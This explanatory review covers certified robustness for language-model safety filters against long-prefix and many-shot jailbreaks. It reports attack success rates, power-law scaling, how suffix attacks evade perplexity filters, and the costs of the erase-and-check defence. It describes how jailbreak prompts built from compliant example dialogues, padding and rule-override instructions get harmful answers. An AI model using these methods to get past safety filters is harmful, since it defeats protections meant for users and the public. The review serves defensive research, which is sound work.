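# Can robustness guarantees for language models cover attacks of any length, such as long prefixes and many-shot prompts?

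## What does a robustness certificate promise, and how is the size of an attack measured?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated set can change a machine-learning system's decision. Researchers developed such proofs mainly for image classifiers and have since extended them to text, including prompts for large language models. Most certificates for text cover attacks that change or add a few words, but some attacks that work on language models add thousands.

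A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text a user submits is the prompt, and the model generates its answer one token at a time, based on the prompt and the answer so far. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. In many current models it is hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a prompt can be as long as a novel.

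Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and many add a safety filter, a separate classifier that labels a text harmful or safe. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". A jailbreak can be short. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites a success rate of up to 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for an automated method that appends 20 tokens to the request. A long-prefix attack places a lot of text before the request. In a many-shot prompt, that text is a series of example dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

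### The definition

Write f for the classifier, x for an input, and N(x) for a neighbourhood of x, meaning the set of inputs into which the attacker may turn x. A certificate, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, define it, is a guarantee that

f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in N(x).

The choice of N(x) is the threat model. Often N(x) contains everything within some distance r of x, and the number of interest is then the largest r for which the equation holds. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, write it as

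r_cert(x) = sup { δ ≥ 0 : f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ δ },

where D is the measure of distance and "sup" picks out the upper limit of the set. For a large model this exact value is usually out of reach. What a method provides in practice is a provable lower bound, and that bound is the certified radius. Each input has its own. A filter might have radius 6 at one request and 0 at the next, which is why papers report averages or medians.

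Certificates are sound but usually not complete, in the terms Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. If a certificate exists, no attack in the set succeeds, but the lack of one doesn't mean that an attack would succeed. Complete methods, which settle every case, exist for small networks, but Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that the problem is NP-complete, which keeps these methods from scaling up.

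A certificate also preserves f's original decision, even if that decision is wrong. If a filter labels a harmful request safe before any attack is added, a proof that nobody can change the label provides no protection.

### Proof against track record

An empirical defence has withstood the attacks tried on it so far, but it comes without a proof. Such defences have a poor record. Huang and colleagues recall that new attacks broke the defences in six of nine defence papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, months before it took place. Vassilev and colleagues mention one evaluation that bypassed 10 methods for detecting attacks and another that circumvented 13 defences.

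Later attacks have also defeated defences for language models. A perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model assigns low probability, works well on gibberish suffixes, but attackers then generated suffixes that read naturally. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested four defences without randomness on three open models, using an attacker with full knowledge of the model and defence. The share of harmful requests refused fell to 0% in eleven of the twelve combinations and was 2% in the twelfth.

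The same attack left refusal rates between 62% and 88% against three defences that randomly alter the input. Chen and colleagues argue that random alteration makes attacks harder to find without removing them, so these rates are only an upper limit on true robustness. A certificate gives a lower limit, and theirs is low. For a filter built on GPT-4o with one kind of random alteration, the average certified radius is 2.02 substituted tokens. The certificate and the test establish little about attacks larger than two substituted tokens but smaller than the 20-token suffixes used in the test.

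More testing will not close such a gap, because there are too many possible attacks to try. Huang and colleagues estimate that checking every attack on a program file would take more than 10³⁰⁸ model queries if the attacker can make 128 one-byte edits.

### Why the measure for images does not fit

An image is a fixed-length list of numbers, and the usual attacker may add a small amount to each. The neighbourhood of an image x₀ is the set of all x with ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖·‖ₚ combines the changes into one number (for p = 1 it adds up their sizes, for p = ∞ it takes the largest). This definition assumes that the attacker wants the image to look unaltered.

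Tokens are discrete symbols, so you can't change them by adding a small amount. In an example from Huang and colleagues, adding values such as −0.09 and 0.07 to a four-byte sequence gives a result that is no longer a sequence of bytes. Length is a worse problem, because if x has six tokens and x′ has nine, the difference x′ − x is undefined.

Padding the input is a partial fix. For suffix attacks, Chen and colleagues count substitutions within a padded region and certify an average of 6.41 for a filter built on Llama-3-8B. But padding requires a maximum length set in advance, which a long enough attack would exceed. The assumption that an attack makes only a small change is also doubtful for jailbreaks. Kumar and colleagues observe that the attacker has no need to hide anything, and that the added text can be longer than the request.

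### Six measures of attack size

The examples in the table alter the request "explain how to forge a passport", where each word counts as one token. For each measure in use, the table gives one altered text within the stated limit and one outside it.

| Measure and limit | Within the limit | Outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions at fixed length (Hamming distance), at most 1 | describe how to forge a passport | please explain how to forge a passport |
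| Edit distance, at most 2 | how to forge a passport please | please explain exactly how to quickly forge a passport |
| Contiguous insertion, at most 4 tokens | explain how to forge a passport for my spy novel | please explain exactly how to forge a passport |
| Scattered insertion, at most 4 tokens | please explain exactly how to quickly forge a passport | describe how to forge a passport |
| Corrupted documents, at most 1 | the request unchanged, plus one retrieved web page that the attacker wrote | the same with two such pages |
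| No limit | any text at all, including a thousand example dialogues followed by the request | nothing |

Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Many certificates for text use it, but as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED*, these certificates no longer apply if an attacker inserts a single word. Hamming distance also exaggerates small edits that shift the other words to new positions. "How to forge a passport please" differs from the original at all six positions, although the attacker only dropped one word and added another.

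Edit distance measures the size of an attack as the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original text into the altered one. In an example from CERT-ED, an attacker inserts two words into a spam message to get it past a classifier. The certified radius at that message is 3 edits, so the proof covers this attack, which takes 2.

A contiguous insertion adds one unbroken block of tokens to a request. Kumar and colleagues write the result as P₁ + α + P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the two parts of the request and α is the attack. The block is a suffix when P₂ is empty and a prefix when P₁ is empty. In a scattered insertion, which they call "infusion", the attacker can put each token anywhere. Every contiguous insertion of l tokens is also a scattered insertion, and every scattered insertion of l tokens lies within edit distance l. A proof for edit distance 20 would therefore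 also cover 20-token suffixes, but a proof for suffixes would not cover the substitution of even one word.

This makes radii hard to compare across papers. The median radii in CERT-ED range from 2 to 8 words over five datasets. These are smaller than the 20 tokens in a certificate for suffixes, but they cover many more kinds of change. The unit also matters, since an edit may affect a byte, a word or a whole machine instruction. Huang and colleagues (2024) also count the texts that each certificate covers. For news articles of about 385 words on average, the median radius of 8 covers more than 10⁵⁴ altered texts, but it doesn't cover an article with nine words added.

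*AdaptDel* (2025) notes that when an attacker can only insert tokens, or only delete them, the distance from x to x′ is not the same as the distance from x′ to x. The direction matters because the defender sees only the altered text. If the attacker can insert up to l tokens, the original is one of the texts produced by deleting up to l tokens from the altered text. Zargarbashi and colleagues call this set the inverse ball, and the certificate has to hold over it. Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, makes these deletions and runs the filter on each shortened copy.

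For systems that retrieve passages and give them to the model with the question, the size of an attack can be measured by the number of corrupted passages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposes generating a separate answer from each group of passages, so that a few corrupted passages can affect only a few answers. Length doesn't affect this count, so a corrupted passage counts as one whether it contains a sentence or a hundred pages of dialogue.

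### What the proof is about

A filter's decision is the easiest thing to certify, since a filter has two possible outputs and the definition above applies directly. Kumar and colleagues certify only that a request the filter flags stays flagged whatever the attacker adds, up to the limit. Added text may still cause the filter to flag a safe request, but they see little reason for users to try to get their own harmless questions refused.

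When an attack can add a lot of text, it is less clear that a certificate should guarantee the filter's decision, because the correct label can change. Chen and colleagues note that 20 added tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. The problem is worse if the attacker can insert any number of words anywhere in the request. A long novel may well contain the words "explain", "how", "to", "forge", "a" and "passport" in that order, so it can be produced by inserting words into that request. A filter guaranteed to label the request harmful after any such insertion would have to flag the novel.

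The model's answer is harder to certify. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with tampered training data, explains that changing one token of the answer alters the probabilities of all the later ones. A certificate for the tenth token therefore holds only if the first nine stay the same. Requiring an identical answer is also too strict, since a refusal in different words is still a refusal. Chen and colleagues describe two alternatives. One certifies only that the answer does not begin with "sure", which stops only attacks that aim for that word. The other adds a judge that marks each answer safe or unsafe, and certifies the verdict. They consider the second method general but hard to make practical, and they experiment only with filters.

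A third possibility is to bound the probability of an answer. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, write S for the set of all token sequences of any length and L(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Their atomic certificate is the statement

L(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every x in S.

The model may still produce y, but no prompt can raise the probability of y above ε_y. This bound covers only one answer, and harmful content can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Even if the bound on each wording is small, the probability that the model produces one of them may still be large.

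### Certain proofs and probable ones

Li and colleagues separate deterministic verification, which never certifies an input that an attack could flip, from probabilistic verification, which has a small chance, fixed in advance, of doing so. Nearly all methods based on randomized smoothing are probabilistic. In these methods, the defender classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and decides by the share of votes. Computing the exact share would require classifying every possible copy, so the defender estimates it from a sample. CERT-ED computes each radius from 4,000 copies at a 95% confidence level, which leaves a 5% risk that an unlucky sample produces a radius that is too large. This risk doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, because a valid radius holds against every attack within it.

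Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that takes much less computation. In one experiment on images, they cut the certification step from 1,950 runs of the model to one. The guarantee holds only on average over future inputs. The expected share of inputs that are certified even though an attack has changed the model's prediction is at most 5%. This requires the inputs, before any attack, to come from the same distribution as a calibration sample, and someone seeking a jailbreak can violate that requirement by choosing an unusual request.

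Other proofs hold only if attacks behave a certain way. The certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence that scrambles characters in the prompt, assumes that every attack fails once k or more characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that success rates decline gradually instead of dropping to zero.

### "Up to size r" and "for every prompt"

Most certificates cover every input x′ within a distance r of the original input x, written D(x, x′) ≤ r, while Emde and colleagues' certificate covers every input in a set S. A many-shot prompt of 10,000 tokens lies far outside a radius of 8, so a distance-based certificate with that radius gives no protection against it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, states that when an attack falls outside a certificate's conditions, "the defense inherits whatever the raw model does".

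A model with a context window of W tokens can receive a request of n tokens with at most W − n tokens added. For the six-word request and a window of 200,000 tokens, a certificate for scattered insertion would need a radius of 199,994 to cover every way of adding text. A guarantee for every prompt would have to cover even more, because it would include prompts that don't contain the original request.

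## How does the power of long prefixes and many-shot prompts grow with their length?

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without a change to their parameters. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next English word too. This ability, called in-context learning, is one of the main reasons long context windows are useful. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) found that many examples, unlike a few, can override biases that a model acquired in its original training.

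A many-shot prompt uses the same ability against safety training. Safety training makes the model usually refuse harmful requests, but after a hundred dialogues in which an assistant complies with them, the most natural continuation is another compliant answer.

Long prompts can also weaken refusals without containing any harmful examples, for reasons that are less clear. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) find in *When Refusals Fail* that models get worse at tasks of all kinds in long contexts. They suggest that training concentrates on short texts, so a very long prompt is unlike anything the model was trained on. This could also explain why refusals weaken.

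### The first many-shot experiments

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, introduced the attack and tested it on five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. They ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0. With four examples or fewer, it gave harmful answers to under 1% of requests in each of four categories. For requests about deception, the rate was 6% with 16 examples, 37% with 64 and 73% with 205. For violent or hateful content, the rate rose more slowly and reached 39%. The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rates showed no sign of levelling off.

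Milder misbehaviour needed fewer examples. About eight were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult the user in more than half of its answers to ordinary questions. About 128 made all five models give harmful answers close to 100% of the time on yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic traits.

A separate group within the team repeated the test with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on Claude 2.0 in 31% of cases. The best attack that HarmBench's developers had tried on this model succeeded in 2%.

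### The power law

Success rates are a crude measure when an attack rarely works, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They found that it depends on the number of examples n as follows:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of the answer, and E is the average over many requests. The left-hand side is the negative log-likelihood, which falls towards zero as P approaches 1, so a lower value means a stronger attack. C sets the starting level, and the exponent α determines how fast the value falls as the attacker adds examples. K is the floor that the value approaches.

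If K is zero, taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log(negative log-likelihood) = log C − α·log n

The intercept of this line is log C and its slope is −α. To push the negative log-likelihood down to some level L, the attacker needs

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

examples. A defender who raises C therefore makes the attack longer, and if α is small, much longer. With α = 0.1, doubling C multiplies the required number of examples by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. But the number stays finite as long as α is above zero and K is below L.

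K is the most interesting term for a guarantee at any length, because if it were large, the average log-probability of the harmful answer would stay low however many examples the attacker added. But a fitted curve would be evidence of this limit rather than a certificate, since it describes an average, and only for the kind of prompt that the researchers tried.

The same kind of curve appeared on six benchmarks unrelated to safety, including tests of logic and general knowledge. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. If so, it may be hard to remove the weakness without also removing a useful ability. Within one family of models, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples. The paper also cites a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour a model is capable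 of.

### Which parameters safety training changed

Developers usually train for safety with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for them. Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed during both. The intercept rose, so a harmful answer became less likely at the start of the curve. The exponent did not fall, and they saw no significant shift in K.

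They then trained specifically against the attack, using harmless answers to many-shot prompts with up to 10 examples, and tested on prompts with up to 30. The intercept again rose and the exponent hardly changed.

Raising the intercept stops an attack if the attack then needs more examples than fit into the context window. Anil and colleagues accept that this might work for some deployed models, but they object that attackers can combine many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks, which lowers the intercept again and shortens the attack.

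A much simpler defence, placing a written warning to the model before and after the user's prompt, did better in their tests. At 205 examples, it cut the attack success rate on requests about deception from 61% to 2%. They did not measure how the warning affected helpfulness, and they used standard attack prompts, which contained nothing to counteract the warning.

### A replication with a better result

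Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same power-law relationship in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some many-shot attacks that end in a proper refusal or a polite answer.

They combined this with input sanitization. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. A company that hosts a model can strip these markers from user input, so the attacker can only use imitations of them.

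The table gives the percentage of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate. Each figure comes from 100 attacks at the greatest length tested, which was 28 examples for the third set of harmful questions and 48 for the others.

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Before, markers stripped | After, markers stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56 | 98 | 99 | 98 |
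| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 100 | 27 | 99 |

The second and third sets came from sources the training had not used, so the effect carried over to new questions. The side effects were small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned a new task from examples equally well. In long ordinary conversations, though, the judges tended to prefer the original model's answers.

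Fine-tuning also flattened the slope, which Anil and colleagues had not achieved. On three of the four sets, the slope was no longer downward. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference partly to their training data, which included attacks with imitation markers. They also suspect that a small model has trouble interpreting unfamiliar markers. If so, stripping the markers would help less with larger models.

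The two experiments also differ in whether they tested attacks longer than those used in training. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 examples and tested on up to 30, so they measured whether resistance extends to longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 examples for harmful questions and 65 for insults, and tested on no more than 48. Their result is good evidence that training works at the lengths it covers, but much weaker evidence about longer attacks.

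Their fitted line for the first set of harmful questions gives an idea of what might happen beyond that. It plots the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood per token. For the fine-tuned model, with markers left in place, the intercept is 0.10 and the slope is −0.011, which matches their measurements if it is the change per doubling of n. Going from 1 example to 48 takes 5.6 doublings, so the line predicts

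0.10 − 0.011 × 5.6 ≈ 0.04,

and the measured value is 0.03. They estimate that jailbreaks begin on this set when the negative log-likelihood per token is around 1, where its logarithm is zero. The line gets there after 0.10 / 0.011 ≈ 9.1 doublings, or about 550 examples.

Ackerman and Panickssery's own projection is about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Both numbers are rough, because a small change in the slope greatly changes the projected number of examples. Their reported uncertainty of ±0.002 in the slope allows anything from about 200 to about 2,200 examples, even with the intercept fixed at exactly 0.10. The threshold is also approximate, since the original model with the markers stripped had already slightly passed it at 48 examples, when 99% of its answers were still appropriate.

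The projected attack is 32,000 tokens long, about four times the model's reported context window of 8,192 tokens. But other researchers have run the same model with a window of 128,000 tokens, which would easily fit the attack.

### Length against content

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether many-shot attacks work because of the added text's content or its length. Their main tests used six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and 50 harmful requests that the models refused without added text. They filled contexts of up to about 128,000 tokens with different material and repeated each test five times with the examples in a new order.

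Each prompt began with either a neutral instruction or one of two that told the model to ignore its usual rules. Most of the comparisons used one of these two, so they measure the effect of length on top of another jailbreak. The table gives attack success rates in percent under that instruction, with harmful examples of about 250 tokens each.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
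|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 79 | 45 | 57 | 28 | 0 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7 | 5 | 23 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 44 | 33 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 88 |

None of the six success rates rises steadily with the number of examples. For Qwen2.5-14B, one example worked far better than 512. Llama-3.1-70B seemed safe with 16 to 256 examples, then failed almost completely at 512, close to the limit of its context window. With the neutral instruction, the attack's success rate on this model also jumped from 4% at 256 examples to 78% at 512. A developer who had tested the model only up to 64,000 tokens would have seen no sign of these failures.

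This is consistent with the power law, which describes the probability of a particular answer. Kim and colleagues show that in Llama-3.1-8B the negative log-likelihood kept falling as they added examples, while the success rate stayed close to zero. A harmful answer can become steadily more likely and remain less likely than a refusal. The curve is therefore a poor guide to when a given model will start giving harmful answers.

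Kim and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-70B only partly support their conclusion that context length is the main factor and that content matters little. At the full 128,000 tokens, the attack succeeded in 80% to 88% of cases whether the context held 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. But at about 8,000 tokens, the rates were 6% with the long examples, 2% with the medium ones and 68% with the short ones.

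At full length, the success rate also depended on the kind of text. It was 88% with harmful examples, 33% with harmless questions and answers, 15% with ordinary essays and 95% with meaningless filler text.

There is firmer evidence that the added text does not have to be harmful, so a filter that looks for harmful examples in the prompt can miss these attacks. This may also be an effect of training. Before instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones. Afterwards, it was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported using fine-tuning to improve Llama 3.1's resistance to many-shot attacks, which may have made the model more resistant to harmful examples without making it safer in long contexts generally.

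Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that adding long, harmless text on a related topic raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 23.7% to 58.8%.

### Newer models and larger windows

Hadeliya and colleagues tested four models from 2025 as agents, which carried out tasks in several steps using tools. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful tasks and recorded how often each model refused. In their main test the padding was random tokens, so it tested the effect of length alone.

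The models reacted in different ways:

- GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout, with no decline as the padding grew.
- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less and less. The paper's abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while its results section describes a fall by half.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, and more often near the limit of its window.

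A lower refusal rate did not always mean more harm. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues also doubt that all the extra refusals come from safety training, since a confused model may refuse for other reasons. GPT-5's steady result is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence of how GPT-5 would respond to a many-shot prompt, because random padding is a much weaker attack than hundreds of examples chosen to change the model's behaviour.

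A long context can also hide the harmful request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests 15 frontier models with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, in which the prompt never states the request and the model has to infer it from scattered fragments. A certificate for inserted text would not apply to these prompts, even with a radius as large as the context window, because they contain no intact request.

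Context windows have grown quickly. GPT-3 could process about 2,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues list windows of 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.1, 400,000 for GPT-5, 1 million for GPT-4.1-nano and 2 million for Grok 4 Fast.

### How far this is from 20 tokens

Researchers first tested certified defences for language models on much shorter attacks, such as the 20-token suffixes in Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check experiments. The table compares their lengths with those in the experiments above.

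| Added text | Tokens | Multiple of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix from an automated search | 20 | 1 |
| Longest attacks in Ackerman and Panickssery | about 8,000 | 400 |
| Longest attacks in Anil and colleagues | nearly 70,000 | 3,500 |
| Longest contexts in Kim and colleagues | about 128,000 | 6,400 |
| Longest padding in Hadeliya and colleagues (GPT-4.1-nano) | 800,000 | 40,000 |
| Context window of Grok 4 Fast | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

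A certificate for 20-token suffixes is too short to cover even one typical example. The shortest examples that Kim and colleagues used averaged about 64 tokens, and Claude 2.0 still refused nearly every request after four examples. Many-shot prompts therefore started to work on that model at lengths well beyond those the certificate covers.

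## Can a filter that checks shortened copies of a prompt cover additions of any length?

The certificate for 20-token suffixes comes from erase-and-check, the method of Kumar and colleagues. The length of 20 is a setting, and the proof works equally well for 20,000 tokens. But defenders don't choose such a large number because the method would then require too much computation and flag too many harmless prompts.

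### The method and its proof

Erase-and-check needs a safety filter and a maximum erase length d. To protect against suffixes, it handles each prompt as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on the rest. Do the same with the last two tokens erased, the last three, and so on up to d.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter labels any of these texts harmful.

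Suppose an attacker appends four meaningless tokens to "explain how to forge a passport", and the filter labels the resulting text safe. Erasing those four tokens restores the original request. If the filter flags that request, erase-and-check flags the attack.

The general proof takes one line. Write P for the request and α for the added text, which has |α| tokens. Erasing the last |α| tokens of P + α leaves P, so

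if the filter flags P, then erase-and-check flags P + α for every α with |α| ≤ d.

The argument doesn't depend on the wording of α or on how much the attacker knows about the filter. If the filter's answers are partly random, the chance that erase-and-check flags P + α is at least the chance that the filter flags P.

For contiguous insertions, the method erases each unbroken block of up to d tokens in turn, and one of these blocks is exactly the inserted sequence α. This takes about n·d checks for a prompt of n tokens. For scattered insertions, the method erases each possible set of up to d tokens in turn, and one of these sets is exactly the attacker's tokens. The number of sets grows roughly as n^d.

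The proof extends to any length because one copy labelled harmful is enough to flag the prompt. Kumar and colleagues also analyse a variant that flags a prompt only if the filter labels most of the copies harmful. This variant can't certify a suffix of more than d/2 tokens, because the copies that still contain attack text could then outvote the rest. Methods that vote over random deletions have a similar difficulty.

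### The original tests

The guarantee depends only on how the filter labels the original requests, so Kumar and colleagues could measure it in 2023 without running any attacks. They tested two filters on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Llama 2, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", detected 92% of them. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained on 400 of the requests and on safe prompts, detected all of the other 120. These are the certified detection rates for all three kinds of insertion, whatever the value of d.

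Without the erasing step, an automated search found 12-token suffixes that reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

The method also blocks some safe prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured this on 520 safe prompts written by ChatGPT, such as a request to explain supply and demand. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 version let 97% of them through, and the DistilBERT version let through 98% of a test set of 120. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster for contiguous insertions, and they tested it only up to 12 tokens. DistilBERT still let 98.3% through at 30 tokens, probably because its training included shortened copies of safe prompts, labelled safe.

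For scattered insertions, running time became the main problem. The table gives the results for DistilBERT.

| Scattered tokens erased, at most | Safe prompts let through | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

The safe prompts averaged about 14 tokens. A prompt of that length has 105 copies with one or two tokens missing, and 6,475 with up to six missing. Each check therefore took roughly three or four milliseconds on a single A100 graphics processor. Newer hardware is faster, but each additional token removed from a longer prompt multiplies the number of copies many times.

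As a shortcut, Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the copies, which caught more than 90% of the suffix attacks in their test. But this version has no certificate, since it may skip the copy with exactly the attack removed.

### Erasing without a limit

If d is as large as the prompt, the certificate covers additions of any length. The DistilBERT test on contiguous insertions already met this condition. None of its safe prompts was longer than 30 tokens, so erasing up to 30 meant trying every possible block. This explains why the time per prompt hardly rose, from 0.28 seconds when erasing up to 10 tokens to 0.30 seconds when erasing up to 30. How the filter performs on long prompts remains an open question.

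The table gives the number of checks for an input of 100,000 tokens when the attacker may have added any number of those tokens. The last column assumes that the original request has at most 50 tokens.

| Where the attacker can add text | Request of any length | Request of at most 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Only after the request | 100,000 | 50 |
| Only before the request | 100,000 | 50 |
| One block before, after or inside the request | 5 billion | 1,325 |
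| Both before and after an unbroken request | 5 billion | 5 million |
| Anywhere, token by token | about 10³⁰¹⁰³ | more than 10¹⁸⁵ |

If the attacker can only add text after the request, the request starts at the beginning of the input and only its end is unknown, so an input of 100,000 tokens leaves 100,000 possibilities. The number is the same if the attacker can only add text before the request. If the attacker can add text on both sides, the start and the end are both unknown, and the request could be any unbroken block of the input. An input of n tokens contains n(n + 1)/2 such blocks, which is about 5 billion for n = 100,000.

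If the request is known to be at most 50 tokens long, the filter has far fewer copies to check. A request that stays in one piece can start at about 100,000 places and have 50 possible lengths, which makes about 5 million copies. If the attack is a single inserted block, the request must be at the beginning of the input, at the end, or split between the two. That leaves only 1,325 copies to check, and the number is the same for an input of 2 million tokens.

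If each check takes three thousandths of a second, 1,325 checks take four seconds and 5 million take about four hours. Five billion would take nearly six months if all the copies were short, but most would have thousands of tokens and take longer to check. Running checks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

The method assumes a limit on the length of the request instead of the length of the attack, which is much less restrictive. The longest request in AdvBench has 33 tokens. An attacker gains nothing by writing a longer request if it contains an unbroken harmful passage of at most 50 tokens that the method checks and the filter flags. The certificate fails only if the harmful meaning needs more than 50 tokens.

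### How false alarms add up

Every check on a harmless prompt is another chance for the filter to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a harmless text with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in m checks is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If p is 1 in 10,000, the filter would wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless prompts with 50 checks, 12% with 1,325, and 99.995% with 100,000. To keep false alarms down to 1% with 100,000 checks, p could be at most about 1 in 10 million.

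In practice, the checks are strongly correlated, because two copies that differ by one token usually get the same label. In the test on scattered insertions, DistilBERT checked thousands of copies of each safe prompt and wrongly flagged only one prompt in 120. If errors were independent, the error rate per check would have to be about one in 800,000. More likely, a filter that accepts a harmless prompt also accepts nearly all of its shortened copies, especially after training on such copies.

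Correlation helps less with long documents, which contain many unrelated passages. A text of 100,000 tokens can be divided into 2,000 separate passages of 50 tokens. Even if all the checks within a passage always agreed, a filter with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per passage would wrongly flag 18% of harmless documents. At 1 in 1,000, it would flag 86%. Little can be inferred about the real rate from the 2023 tests, since all their safe prompts were short.

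Some false alarms would happen even with a perfect filter. "How do I steal a car in a video game?" is harmless, but erasing its last four words leaves a harmful request. A long document can also quote harmful requests, as Kumar and colleagues' paper does when it prints several from AdvBench as examples. If a user pasted that paper into a chatbot and asked for a summary, a version of erase-and-check that allows for text on both sides would have to flag the prompt, because its threat model counts a harmful request surrounded by other text as an attack.

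### Detectors that added content can never fool

If erase-and-check has no limit on the erase length and the attacker can only append text, a longer input adds new shortened copies to check and keeps all the earlier ones, so a flagged prompt stays flagged. A detector is called monotone if adding text can never lower its harm score. Computer security researchers developed monotone detectors for malware and spam, where attackers have long hidden malicious content among harmless content.

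Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, describe a program by a list of features x, such as the files it opens and the libraries it loads. Write x ≤ x′ if no feature is lower in x than in x′. A detector f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

An attacker can easily make a program open extra files, but can't easily stop it from opening the files it needs. Attacks therefore raise these features, which raises the score. Some features have to be reversed so that attacks raise them too. For example, removing Microsoft's digital signature from a program is easy and forging one is hard, so the detector treats the absence of a trusted signature as suspicious. Incer and colleagues discarded features that an attacker can easily change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts.

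They trained and tested their monotone detector on scans of 1.1 million programs. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, it detected 62% of malware, compared with 75% for an ordinary detector. They then combined the two, so that an alarm from either was enough. One such combination detected 73% of malware. The monotone detector accounted for 56 of these 73 percentage points, and malware could not evade it by adding any amount of content.

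Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, obtained the same property by forbidding negative weights. A simple spam filter adds up a weight for each word in a message and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Words typical of ordinary mail normally get negative weights, so spammers can lower the total by adding them. An attacker with full knowledge of the filter could get every spam message in one collection past it by adding seven words, and every one in another by adding four. Once all weights were zero or positive, added words could no longer lower the total, so the attack became impossible.

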